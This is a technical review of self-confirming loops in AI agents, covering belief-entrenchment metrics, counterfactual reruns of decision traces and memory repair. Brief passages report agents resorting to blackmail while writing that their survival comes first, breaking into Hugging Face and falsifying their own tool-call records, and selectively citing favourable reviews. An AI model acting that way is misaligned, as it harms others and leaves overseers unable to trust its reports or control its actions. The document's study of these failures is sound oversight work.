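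But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed course in the remaining 110. It wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Suppose a small experiment detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, so an idea that had a 50% chance of working before the test still has a 42% chance after it. If the agent records the idea as ruled out, later sessions may never test it again, as with endpoint B.

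The agents were also selective about feedback. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and they responded to its main criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, although that agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

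### Human researchers select results too

Human researchers also try several analyses and report the best one, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that such undisclosed flexibility can greatly increase false positives in psychology. The usual remedies, registering the plan in advance and holding back some data for a final test, also apply to agents.

Registration needs some adjustment for agents. A human study normally registers its plan before collecting data, but an agent may already have the data on disk and could try an analysis within minutes, then write a plan to match. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises a similar concern about research that uses language models for analysis, since a researcher can rerun a released model as often as they like. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't out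 yet. For an agent, a reviewer can store the plan where the agent can't edit it and release the test data only afterwards.

Someone also has to check that the agent follows its plan. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), one agent wrote a rule for when an effect would count, then ignored it when it summarized its results. It claimed an effect even though its control tests had produced changes just as large. After a reviewer pointed this out, the agent withdrew the claim. Across five projects, the agents accepted 29 of the reviewers' 40 criticisms in full and the other 11 in part.

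*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that independent AI analyses of the same data often disagree on whether a hypothesis is supported, so anyone who can run hundreds of them can usually find the answer they want. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data but opposing prior beliefs, and they often reached opposing conclusions. The paper warns that this kind of bias is hard to detect from the final report alone.

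A stricter threshold can compensate for many attempts. With 20 runs, requiring each to pass at 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%, but the reviewer has to know the number of runs. An agent's software can automatically log every analysis, including the abandoned ones that human researchers rarely record in full. But outsiders often can't see these logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat their runs.

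## Testing a decision trace by rerunning it

A reviewer who knows that a note has no evidence behind it may still not know whether it did any harm, because the agent might have chosen the same plan without it. To find out, the reviewer can restart the agent from a state saved just before the decision, with the note removed, and see whether the decision changes. Each rerun tests only one decision, so the reviewer first has to read the trace to pick the right decision.

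### Marking the trace

The reviewer marks the step where the agent settled on its plan, then lists every later observation relevant to the plan and how the agent responded to each. In the constructed example of the nightly import, the agent guessed at step 4 that the date parser was losing rows and decided at step 9 to rewrite it. The table adds invented later steps.

| Step | Observation | What it suggests | Agent's response |
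|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 rows missing, down from 52, in a smaller file | Nothing until someone compares the loss rates | "The rewrite helped" |
| 22 | One of the missing rows has an ordinary date | Something else lost this row | "Probably a hidden character in the date" |
| 27 | The parser's error log is empty | The parser isn't rejecting rows, unless it fails silently | None |
| 31 | 40 rows still missing from the same file after a second rewrite | The second rewrite did nothing | Plans to support more date formats |

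The plan never changed, although most of these observations count against it. It is best to fill in the third column before reading the agent's response, because even a weak explanation can sound natural once you have read it.

An agent is often right to dismiss an odd result and keep to its plan, so the marked trace doesn't prove that the agent is in a loop, but it does suggest which step to rerun. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends attributing a failure to the earliest fault supported by the trace, because the last visible error may only be where the problem was noticed. Here that means the guess at step 4 and the decision at step 9, not the failed rewrite at step 31.

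### Why the agent's reasons are not enough

The trace usually includes the agent's own explanation of its choice, but that explanation may have had little effect on the choice. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The models often wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers cut off the reasoning just before such a sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's content.

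Removing the statements about survival made almost no difference in any of the four models. An effect of that size would shift a yes-or-no outcome near 50% by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who had only read the traces would probably have picked the wrong cause.

A record can also drive a choice without appearing in the agent's stated reasons. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model each question without the hint, along with the first part of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it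 chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

The reviewer should restart the agent from a point before it first reads the stored rule being tested. If the agent has reasoned for twenty steps from a rule about parsers, deleting the rule at step 21 leaves twenty steps of text that the rule influenced.

### A statistical screen

With many traces, a reviewer can look for entrenchment before paying for any reruns. Suppose an agent gives its diagnosis a 70% chance of being right and is about to run a test. It expects the test to pass with probability 0.6, which would raise its confidence to 90%, and otherwise its confidence would fall to 40%. On average it should end up where it started, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The same holds for any well-calibrated reasoner. If *b* is its current belief and Δ*b* the next change,

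$$E[\Delta b\mid b]=0 \qquad (23)$$

If an agent can predict that it will be more confident tomorrow, it already has reason to be more confident today. Its confidence should therefore be a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value. In a self-confirming loop, the agent becomes more certain each time it rereads its own notes, so its confidence rises predictably, which a martingale would not do.

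He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. A second model reads each step of the reasoning and scores how strongly it expresses a belief, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit a line through many such changes:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon \qquad (24)$$

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which is positive if high beliefs tend to rise more than low ones do. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question.

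| Question | Average score per reasoning step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Will a given event happen? | 0.037 | 0.026 to 0.048 |
| Is a contested opinion from an online forum right? | 0.103 | 0.090 to 0.116 |
| Will a conference accept this paper? | 0.086 | 0.074 to 0.098 |

Scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. If a slope of 0.103 held at every step, two beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 would move from 0.40 apart to 0.65 apart in five steps. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. When a model debated a copy of itself about future events, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but these estimates were noisier, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

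In forecasting, the setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but it is a correlation between setups, and they didn't find it for the conference papers.

The slope also does not detect constant drift, which matters for loops. If an agent becomes five points more confident every round, whatever it believed before, the slope is zero even though equation (23) fails, so a reviewer should also check the average change. Random errors in the belief scores can hide entrenchment too, because a belief that the judge mistakenly scored too high will usually appear to fall at the next step.

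A positive slope may only mean that the early beliefs were too cautious. An agent that assigns 60% probability to claims that are true 80% of the time should become more confident as it thinks them through. Distinguishing this from entrenchment requires comparing the agent's beliefs with outcomes.

The screen needs a lot of data. Suppose an agent's beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the residuals from the fitted line have a standard deviation of 0.1. It then takes 256 independent belief changes for a slope of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, so a single trace has too little data to support a conclusion. He et al. also studied only models reasoning by themselves. Agents that collect evidence between steps, and newer models, may behave differently.

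### The rerun test

In a constructed example, the import agent's memory contains the rule "missing rows usually mean a parser fault". The reviewer restores the state from just before the agent reads this rule and lets the agent work until it states a plan. The reviewer does this 20 times with each of four versions of the memory.

| Version of the memory | Runs that plan to rewrite the parser |
|---|---|
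| Rule intact | 19 of 20 |
| Rule deleted | 8 of 20 |
| Rule reversed ("missing rows are rarely the parser's fault") | 3 of 20 |
| Unrelated rule of similar length deleted | 18 of 20 |

The main comparison is between 19 and 8. Across these 40 runs, 27 led to the plan and 13 did not. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the rule made no difference, so that the 13 runs fell between the two versions by chance. At most one of the 13 landed among the runs with the rule intact. Doubling the probability of that, to allow for an equally uneven split the other way, gives

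$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{27}{20}+13\binom{27}{19}}{\binom{40}{20}}\approx0.0004 \qquad (25)$$

The rule therefore affects the plan. The estimated effect is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 27 to 74.

Deleting any rule makes the memory shorter and may change what the agent retrieves. The fourth version controls for this. Its runs still led to the plan 18 times out of 20, so the content of the deleted rule must matter (p ≈ 0.002 for 18 against 8). Reversing the rule tests whether the agent responds to the claim or just to the mention of parsers. If the plan had still come up in 19 runs after the reversal, the mention alone would have been enough to produce it. The further drop from 8 to 3 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16).

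It is safer to have the agent's own model write the reversed record than to write it by hand. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model itself had generated at that point. A handwritten record may stand out less in a memory store than in a model's reasoning, because memory stores often contain text from several sources.

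One run with the record and one without are not enough to show that the record caused the plan, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns about its own examples. If the record has no effect and the plan appears in 27 of 40 runs whatever the memory contains, 22% of single pairs will still produce the plan only in the run with the record, making the record look like the cause. Twenty runs per version are plenty for an effect as large as the one in the table, but a reviewer needs about 93 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50%.

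The reviewer should decide beforehand what counts as the same plan, then classify the runs without knowing which version of the memory each one used.

### What a difference does and does not prove

The result in the example shows that the plan depends on the rule, but not that the rule is false. A correct warning that tool B corrupts the database would change an agent's plan just as much. Someone still has to count the rows to find out whether the parser loses any.

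The import reviewer also can't tell from the plans alone whether the agent would do better without the rule. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) restores part of a robot's memory and measures both whether the robot's movements change and whether it completes its physical task. The reviewer could similarly let the runs finish. If the agent finds the lost rows in 12 of 20 runs without the rule and 2 of 20 with it, the rule is harmful for this task, even if it is true of imports in general.

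Deleting a record may also have no effect even if that record alone is enough to produce the plan. Suppose the agent's summary, to-do list and memory all contain the claim that the parser is at fault, and any one of them is enough. If the reviewer deletes only the summary, the plan still comes up in 19 of 20 runs, because the other two records remain. Deleting only the to-do list or only the memory entry gives the same result. The reviewer should therefore delete all three together and then restore them one at a time.

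Testing every combination of records quickly becomes impractical, since ten records can be present or absent in 1,024 ways. Reviewers can reduce the work by first tracing the records to their sources. Entries 2 to 6 in the import agent's memory file were all based on the same report, so they can be deleted as a group.

The agent may also come up with the deleted idea again. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove a statement before its content stopped reappearing. One to four removals were enough for the remarks about survival, while planning statements were harder to get rid of. According to *Thought Anchors* (2025), a model that has to replace a sentence expressing uncertainty usually writes another uncertain one. The study therefore also measures the effect using only continuations where the replacement differs in meaning from the original. Macar and colleagues also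 require that the idea not return later in the reasoning.

To judge whether deleting a stored record helps, a reviewer should start with all the runs. If the agent works out the parser theory by itself in eight of 20 runs, the reviewer should count those eight too. Without them, the result estimates what would happen if the agent never thought of the theory, and the remaining 12 runs may differ from the excluded ones in other ways too.

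### Restoring the state

For a rerun to be a fair test, only the text that the agent reads should differ between versions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should provide evidence from such a rerun and measure how accurately the software restores the state. They found no such measurement reported for any of the existing methods they reviewed.

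Their own experiment shows how a restoration can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the model with a fixed program so that it couldn't add variation. Five restored copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

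A reviewer should compare an unedited restored run with the original run, not just with other restored runs. If all the restored runs start from the same faulty copy, comparisons between them can still be valid but may not apply to the run that went wrong.

The reviewer also has to decide whether to restore the files on disk. Deleting the note about the parser but keeping the rewritten parser shows the effect of the note alone, and the damaged files may matter more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct copy of the code each time, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work. To include the effect of the files, the reviewer has to restart the agent from a point before it acted on the belief.

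The model usually can't be restored exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that some newer models may not accept it, so the paper reports how often a replayed model picks the same action. This variation is another reason to run each version many times.

Some tools can't be restored to their earlier state. For example, an email can't be unsent, and a live website may have changed since the original run. One option is to record every tool response during the original run and play the recordings back in the rerun. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that returns a recorded response only if the new request matches the old one exactly. But an agent without the suspect note may make a request that has no recorded response. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the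 test needs an explicit rule for such calls. Returning an error message is a poor choice because the agent may take it as evidence that the tool is broken. Ending the run is also risky because agents without the note are more likely to make new requests, so more of their runs would be lost. If a working copy of the tool exists, it is best to use that to answer the call.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what software must record for exact replay, including model responses, tool results, outside inputs and scheduling decisions. These recordings can contain passwords and personal data, which *Chronicle* (2026) removes before saving anything.

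You can often avoid these problems by stopping each run as soon as the agent states its plan, before it uses a tool that changes anything. This is also much cheaper. If finishing the task costs $3 and reaching the plan costs 10 cents, the 80 runs in the example would cost $8 instead of $240.

Testing everything an agent read takes far more runs. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes each of ten search results in turn at every search step and replays the rest of the run. An agent that makes eight searches therefore needs 80 replays, even with only one per deletion. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the number of replays by testing a random sample of decisions and correcting statistically for the ones it skips.

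### How well reviewers find the decisive step

Reviewers who can't rerun everything have to guess where a run went wrong, and models are not very good at guessing this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an answer counts as correct even if it points to the wrong step by that agent.

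Many runs also contain more than one error. *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark that marks each error separately, has 841 errors in 148 traces, almost six per trace, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). A reviewer may find a real mistake that made no difference to the outcome.

Expert labels are also imperfect, because several different corrections might have saved the same run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) partly allows for this by also accepting answers within a fixed number of steps of the label. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, avoids the problem by replaying runs and inserting an error at a known step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it has 12,326 labels. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

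*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces labels with reruns. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's own action five times as a control. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and one of five after its own action, the model scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

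The researchers gave 13 models 62 failures from a simulated online retailer, averaging 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. The highest setting raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points.

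These scores can't be compared directly with the 14.2% on Who&When, because a repair can work at a different step from the one an expert would have chosen. In the import example, a model could score well by replacing a late step with a row count, without identifying the guess at step 4. The failed runs also came from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to repair than those of stronger models.

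Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif showing that always naming the last step as the decisive one is right 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. This method did little better than chance on failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Diagnosing a finished run and catching a mistake in progress also seem to be different skills. In a second test, five models watched runs live and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of the five at supervising live ones.

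### Reading a very large set of transcripts

In the summer of 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face, three investigators had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes their method in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three came from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model calls, which OpenAI provided free.

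The investigators first checked whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators took a random sample of the messages that the agents had left for one another and looked for the transcript in which each message was written. When OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale, it estimated that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. These were chosen by a simple text search for the place where the agents exchanged messages. With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that created them, and nearly all the others to an agent.

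The investigators ran GPT-5.6 Sol over all the transcripts twelve times, each time to look for one kind of behaviour. The model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, went back to the transcripts for context and wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the reports came to well over a thousand pages.

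An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified the record of their own tool calls. A search for transcript tampering, followed by further analysis, found at least 96 cases. A reviewer looking for loops should likewise search for a specific behaviour, such as an agent stating a claim with more certainty without any new tool result.

The AI readers made mistakes that took some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a serious weakness when searching for loops, because the reader may accept the agent's unsupported belief, much as judges can share an agent's errors. One precaution is to have the reader list the tool results relevant to a claim before it sees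 the agent's interpretation.

Reading a decision trace can't replace rerunning it, but outsiders often lack the access needed to do so. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in incidents and reconstruct those incidents from complete transcripts or environments.

Reviewers can estimate how much an automated search has missed by reading a random sample of what it didn't flag. Suppose a search flags 60 of 1,300 transcripts as containing a loop, and reviewers confirm 45 of them. They read 100 of the 1,240 unflagged transcripts and find three more loops. That suggests about 37 loops in all 1,240, so the search found about 55% of the total.

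## Removing a loop and confirming that it is gone

When a rerun shows that a stored rule is causing bad plans, deleting the rule often isn't enough, because by then the agent has usually acted on it and written other notes that depend on it.

### What survives a deletion

In a constructed example, the import agent's memory contains a chain of four entries.

| Entry | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
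| 1 | Rule | "Missing rows usually mean a parser fault." |
| 2 | Trace, made after reading rule 1 | The agent rewrites a supplier import's parser, then discovers that the input file is incomplete and downloads it again. The task succeeds. |
| 3 | Rule, drawn from trace 2 | "Successful import repairs start with the parser." |
| 4 | Trace, made after reading rule 3 | The agent rewrites another parser, then discovers that the disk is full and frees some space. The task succeeds. |

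Let *S* be the stored rules, *D* the stored rules that descend from rule 1, *M* the traces and *R* the rules that a reviewer deletes. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe the state before (−) and after (+) a deletion that doesn't touch the traces:

$$S^{+}=S^{-}\setminus R,\qquad D^{+}=D^{-}\setminus R,\qquad M^{+}=M^{-} \qquad (26)$$

Deleting only rule 1 leaves rule 3 and both traces in place. If the reviewer also deletes rule 3, the traces still show two successful repairs that began with a parser rewrite, so error reproduction can bring the rule back.

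Equation (26) follows from what deletion means. It shows that we can't assume a rule's consequences disappear with the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule will come back. Wang and colleagues point out that a reviewer can delete the rule's descendants too, and that a surviving trace has no effect unless the agent retrieves it.

Deleting the traces as well would remove the false lesson, but it would also remove the only records that the input file was incomplete (trace 2) and that the disk was full (trace 4).

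### The repair, in order

1. Stop new writes. Pause the scheduler, make the memory store read-only and turn off any background job that summarises or merges memories. Do the same for other agents that share the store, and save a copy of everything.
2. Mark the false claim and everything derived from it. Follow the provenance links forward, from the claim to every entry that the agent wrote after reading it, and from those entries to their own descendants. Move the marked rules and summaries to an archive that the agent can't search, and exclude the marked traces from retrieval and from lesson-writing.
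3. Restore the root observations. For the nightly import, these are the row counts for both nights and the reviewer's own count of 8,000 rows entering the parser and 8,000 leaving it. Useful observations from the marked traces, such as the full disk, go back in as separate entries.
4. Rebuild the summaries, plans and to-do lists from these observations, in a session that hasn't read the old versions.
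5. Rerun the decisions that the agent made with a marked entry in its context. Then decide what to do with the resulting work, such as the rewritten parser, which is still on the disk.
6. Let the agent write again, and watch for the claim's return under any wording.

The order of the repair steps matters. If writing continues during the repair, an agent halfway through a task can save the claim again from its context window. If someone rebuilds the summaries before marking the derived entries, the new summaries will probably repeat those entries.

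The false entry has to be removed from the text that the agent reads, because an agent that sees both the entry and a correction can still answer wrongly. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when its context held the current fact without the obsolete one, but only 33 when it held both. Qwen3 answered 65 correctly with both in context, and it didn't make the other nine mistakes when the obsolete fact was absent.

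Using a model for the clean-up risks losing facts that should stay. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model looks at the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each fact. The model also deleted facts about other subjects, which the new statement didn't affect. For 13.3% of the facts tested, the store's results included no version of the fact.

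An archive makes such mistakes reversible. *Ground Truth First* (2026) recommends replacing records without ever erasing them, but describes a case where the wrong record was replaced. A system had filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, so when the user caught a cold, the record of the cold replaced the record of the allergy. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), replaced facts also leave the active memory, while the observations behind them stay in the history. *MoM* also allows two entries to remain in open conflict and an earlier decision to be reopened, which suits cases where the reviewer can't yet tell which entry is right.

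Merging similar entries during a rebuild can lose details. An early version of the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) merged them, and its score on recalling dialogues fell to 0.13 because the merged facts lacked details needed to answer later questions. The system went back to storing distinct facts separately and retiring only those that a newer fact contradicts.

### Designs that make loops less likely

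A repaired agent can fall into the same loop again if its memory works as before. The table compares four designs by what they leave for the agent to read and by their drawbacks.

| Design | What the agent can read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard abstractions after each task | Past traces and their outcomes | The agent has to work out its lessons again each time and can't build up reliable rules |
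| Lower the grades of suspect memories | Every memory, some with lower grades | Someone has to write a program that detects likely errors |
| Retire superseded entries | Current entries only | The software has to recognise when two entries concern the same thing |
| Add a separate memory-keeping agent | The usual context plus occasional reminders | Another model has to run alongside the agent |

The main experiments on these designs ran each one from the start of the work, so they show whether a design prevents harm from bad memories. They provide less evidence about whether it can rescue an agent already in a loop.

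#### Discarding abstractions

Wang and colleagues call their version Anti-Persistence. The agent stores only traces, outcomes and a log of how well each way of using them worked. Before a task, it either reads similar traces directly or writes itself guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. On the tests described earlier, this agent succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% with stored traces and 49.0% with stored abstractions.

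The agent also learned which kind of guidance to write for each task, which may explain part of its lead. In a more direct comparison, the researchers had agents write guidance the same way and either discard or store it. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
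| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |

Storing guidance left Llama-4-Scout slightly worse at household chores than it was with no memory at all (29.3%). The stronger model lost much less.

Writing new guidance for each task didn't increase the agent's model calls overall. The published figures show about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 with stored traces and 10.2 with stored abstractions. Call counts can mislead, though, because an agent that stops before finishing a task also makes few calls. With both traces and abstractions in memory, Llama-4-Scout averaged 1.2 calls on the science tasks and completed 7% of them.

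Even after guidance is discarded, it can still influence later guidance through the traces. If the agent follows temporary guidance to start with the parser, the trace will show it starting there, and the next guidance written from that trace may repeat the advice.

The main alternative is to clean up the stored rules, and the evidence on it is mixed. One of the baselines deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-tried rules every second round. It averaged 46.7%, below the 49.0% for unpruned abstractions, but it also retrieved and wrote rules differently, so pruning may not have caused the difference. In another test, GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before the shopping agent stored it, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers gave the vetted rules to the agent that discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They give no margins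 of error for either change.

#### Lowering grades, and when it pays

The program that flagged suspect database queries in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* is part of a method called LUCID. LUCID changes a flagged query's grade from correct to incorrect and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged, so a reviewer can easily undo a mistaken change.

Whether lowering grades helps depends on how often the flags are right. Let ρ be the precision of the flags, meaning the share of flagged memories that really are wrong. Let *g* be the average gain from lowering the grade of a wrong memory and *h* the average loss from lowering the grade of a correct one. The expected benefit per flag is ρ*g* − (1 − ρ)*h*, which is positive when

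$$\rho>\frac{h}{g+h} \qquad (27)$$

If the gain *g* from removing a wrong memory equals the loss *h* from removing a correct one, more than half the flags must be right for removal to help. If the loss is four times the gain (*h* = 4*g*), the threshold is 0.80. LUCID's precision on the BIRD database questions was 0.90, so 100 flags would then bring a gain of 90*g* and a loss of 40*g*. If the loss is twelve times the gain (*h* = 12*g*), the threshold is 0.92, and the same 100 flags would do more harm than good, with a gain of 90*g* and a loss of 120*g*.

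The paper gives the threshold for BIRD as 0.5, which assumes that gain and loss are equal, but it doesn't measure either. The agent's results are better evidence that the flags helped. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9% on average across two runs, by 1.9 percentage points in one (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6).

Flags with a precision of 0.90 can also be useless if most of the memories are wrong. In the paper's set of factual answers, 129 of the 144 that the model had approved were wrong, so flags placed at random would have a precision of about 0.90. Lowering 123 grades at random downgraded about 13 of the 15 correct answers and reduced the correlation between grades and truth by 0.16. The check against retrieved evidence also lowered 123 grades, but none of them belonged to correct answers. When correct memories are scarce, each one matters more, so the threshold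 is higher. A reviewer should therefore compare the precision of the flags with the share of memories that were wrong before flagging, which was 0.46 on BIRD.

LUCID can miss many wrong memories, as it did on BIRD, and still help, since the condition concerns only the memories it flags.

#### Retiring entries

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the right tool for a kind of task changes partway through a series of 160 tasks. TEPA stores each observation under a key, such as the type of task, and archives an observation once enough newer ones with the same key contradict it. The table shows success rates after a full reversal, when the previously correct choice had become wrong.

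| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Retires contradicted entries | 0.950 | 0.950 |

A memory that keeps everything can be worse than no memory because the agent can still retrieve outdated answers. If the agent sees an outdated entry in half of its tasks and follows it 80% of the time, outdated entries cause errors in 40% of tasks. The memory then does net harm unless its other entries prevent at least as many errors.

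These results come from fixed programs, not language models, and the keys came from a ready-made scheme. An agent's free-form notes rarely have such keys. In another benchmark, where a language model answered the questions, TEPA scored only 0.040 on questions that required combining several facts.

Retirement also depends on contrary observations, which an agent that avoids endpoint B never makes. Repetition can delay retirement too. TEPA counts the observations that support an entry (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and one of its rules retires the entry when (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) falls below 0.3. Under this rule, an entry with one supporting observation is retired after four contrary ones. If the agent restates the entry nine times and the software counts each restatement as support, retirement takes 25 contrary observations. A second rule, based on recent outcomes, can retire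 entries sooner, but restatements would delay it too if they counted as outcomes. The software should therefore count only root observations, whether they support or contradict the entry.

#### A second agent that keeps the memory

In *Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent manage the working agent's memory. At every step, this memory agent read the last eight messages, updated a store of facts and past attempts, and decided whether to send the working agent a short reminder. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in the main tests.

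| Working agent | Command-line tasks, alone | With memory agent | Customer-service tasks, alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The benchmark had only 85 command-line tasks, so the gains there amount to seven tasks for Sonnet and two for Opus. The stored memory also may not account for much of the gain. In a separate comparison on the customer-service tasks, Sonnet completed 61.2% with the full system and 60.8% when the second model gave advice without storing anything. But the full system's gains were more even, and the version without a store did worse than Sonnet alone on airline tasks.

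The researchers built the system to stop agents from forgetting requirements and repeating failed commands, and they did not test it on self-confirming loops. It could help with some loops. When a customer claimed to have Gold status, the memory agent reminded the working agent to rely on the airline's records, which listed the customer as a regular member. The system could also make other loops worse. A reminder that an approach has failed saves time if the approach doesn't work, but it would also discourage an agent from trying endpoint B again. Wu and colleagues report that the memory agent sometimes presented a speculative inference too confidently.

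### Trying again and starting empty

If an agent never tests an option it has rejected, the simplest fix is to schedule tests of that option. Suppose endpoint B works 90% of the time and the agent calls it in every twentieth decision, regardless of its notes. After 60 decisions it has made three calls, and the chance that all three failed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the agent instead had a 5% chance of calling B at each decision, the chance of having seen no success would be about 6%.

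If B is broken, the schedule wastes one call in twenty for as long as it runs. If the agent instead doubles the interval after each failure, it tries B at decisions 20, 60, 140 and 300, which is four calls in 300 decisions rather than fifteen. Each attempt has to be a fair test, run on a copy if the action is dangerous. If the agent rejected a research idea after a weak experiment, repeating that experiment helps little. An experiment that detects a real effect 30% of the time will miss it in all three of three attempts in about a third of cases.

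The evidence for scheduled retries is indirect. Wang and colleagues' agent tries each way of using its memory in turn during the first three rounds. After that, it picks one at random 10% of the time. This keeps it from settling too early on one kind of guidance, but it doesn't make the agent retry rejected actions, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the random choices separately.

Clearing the whole memory goes further, since it also removes beliefs that nobody suspects. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions in their simulation. Clearing the memory after the software detected a failure gave a success rate of 0.796 after the reversal. Clearing it exactly when the rules changed, which a real agent couldn't know, gave 0.812. Both did far better than keeping everything, but not as well as retiring only the contradicted entries.

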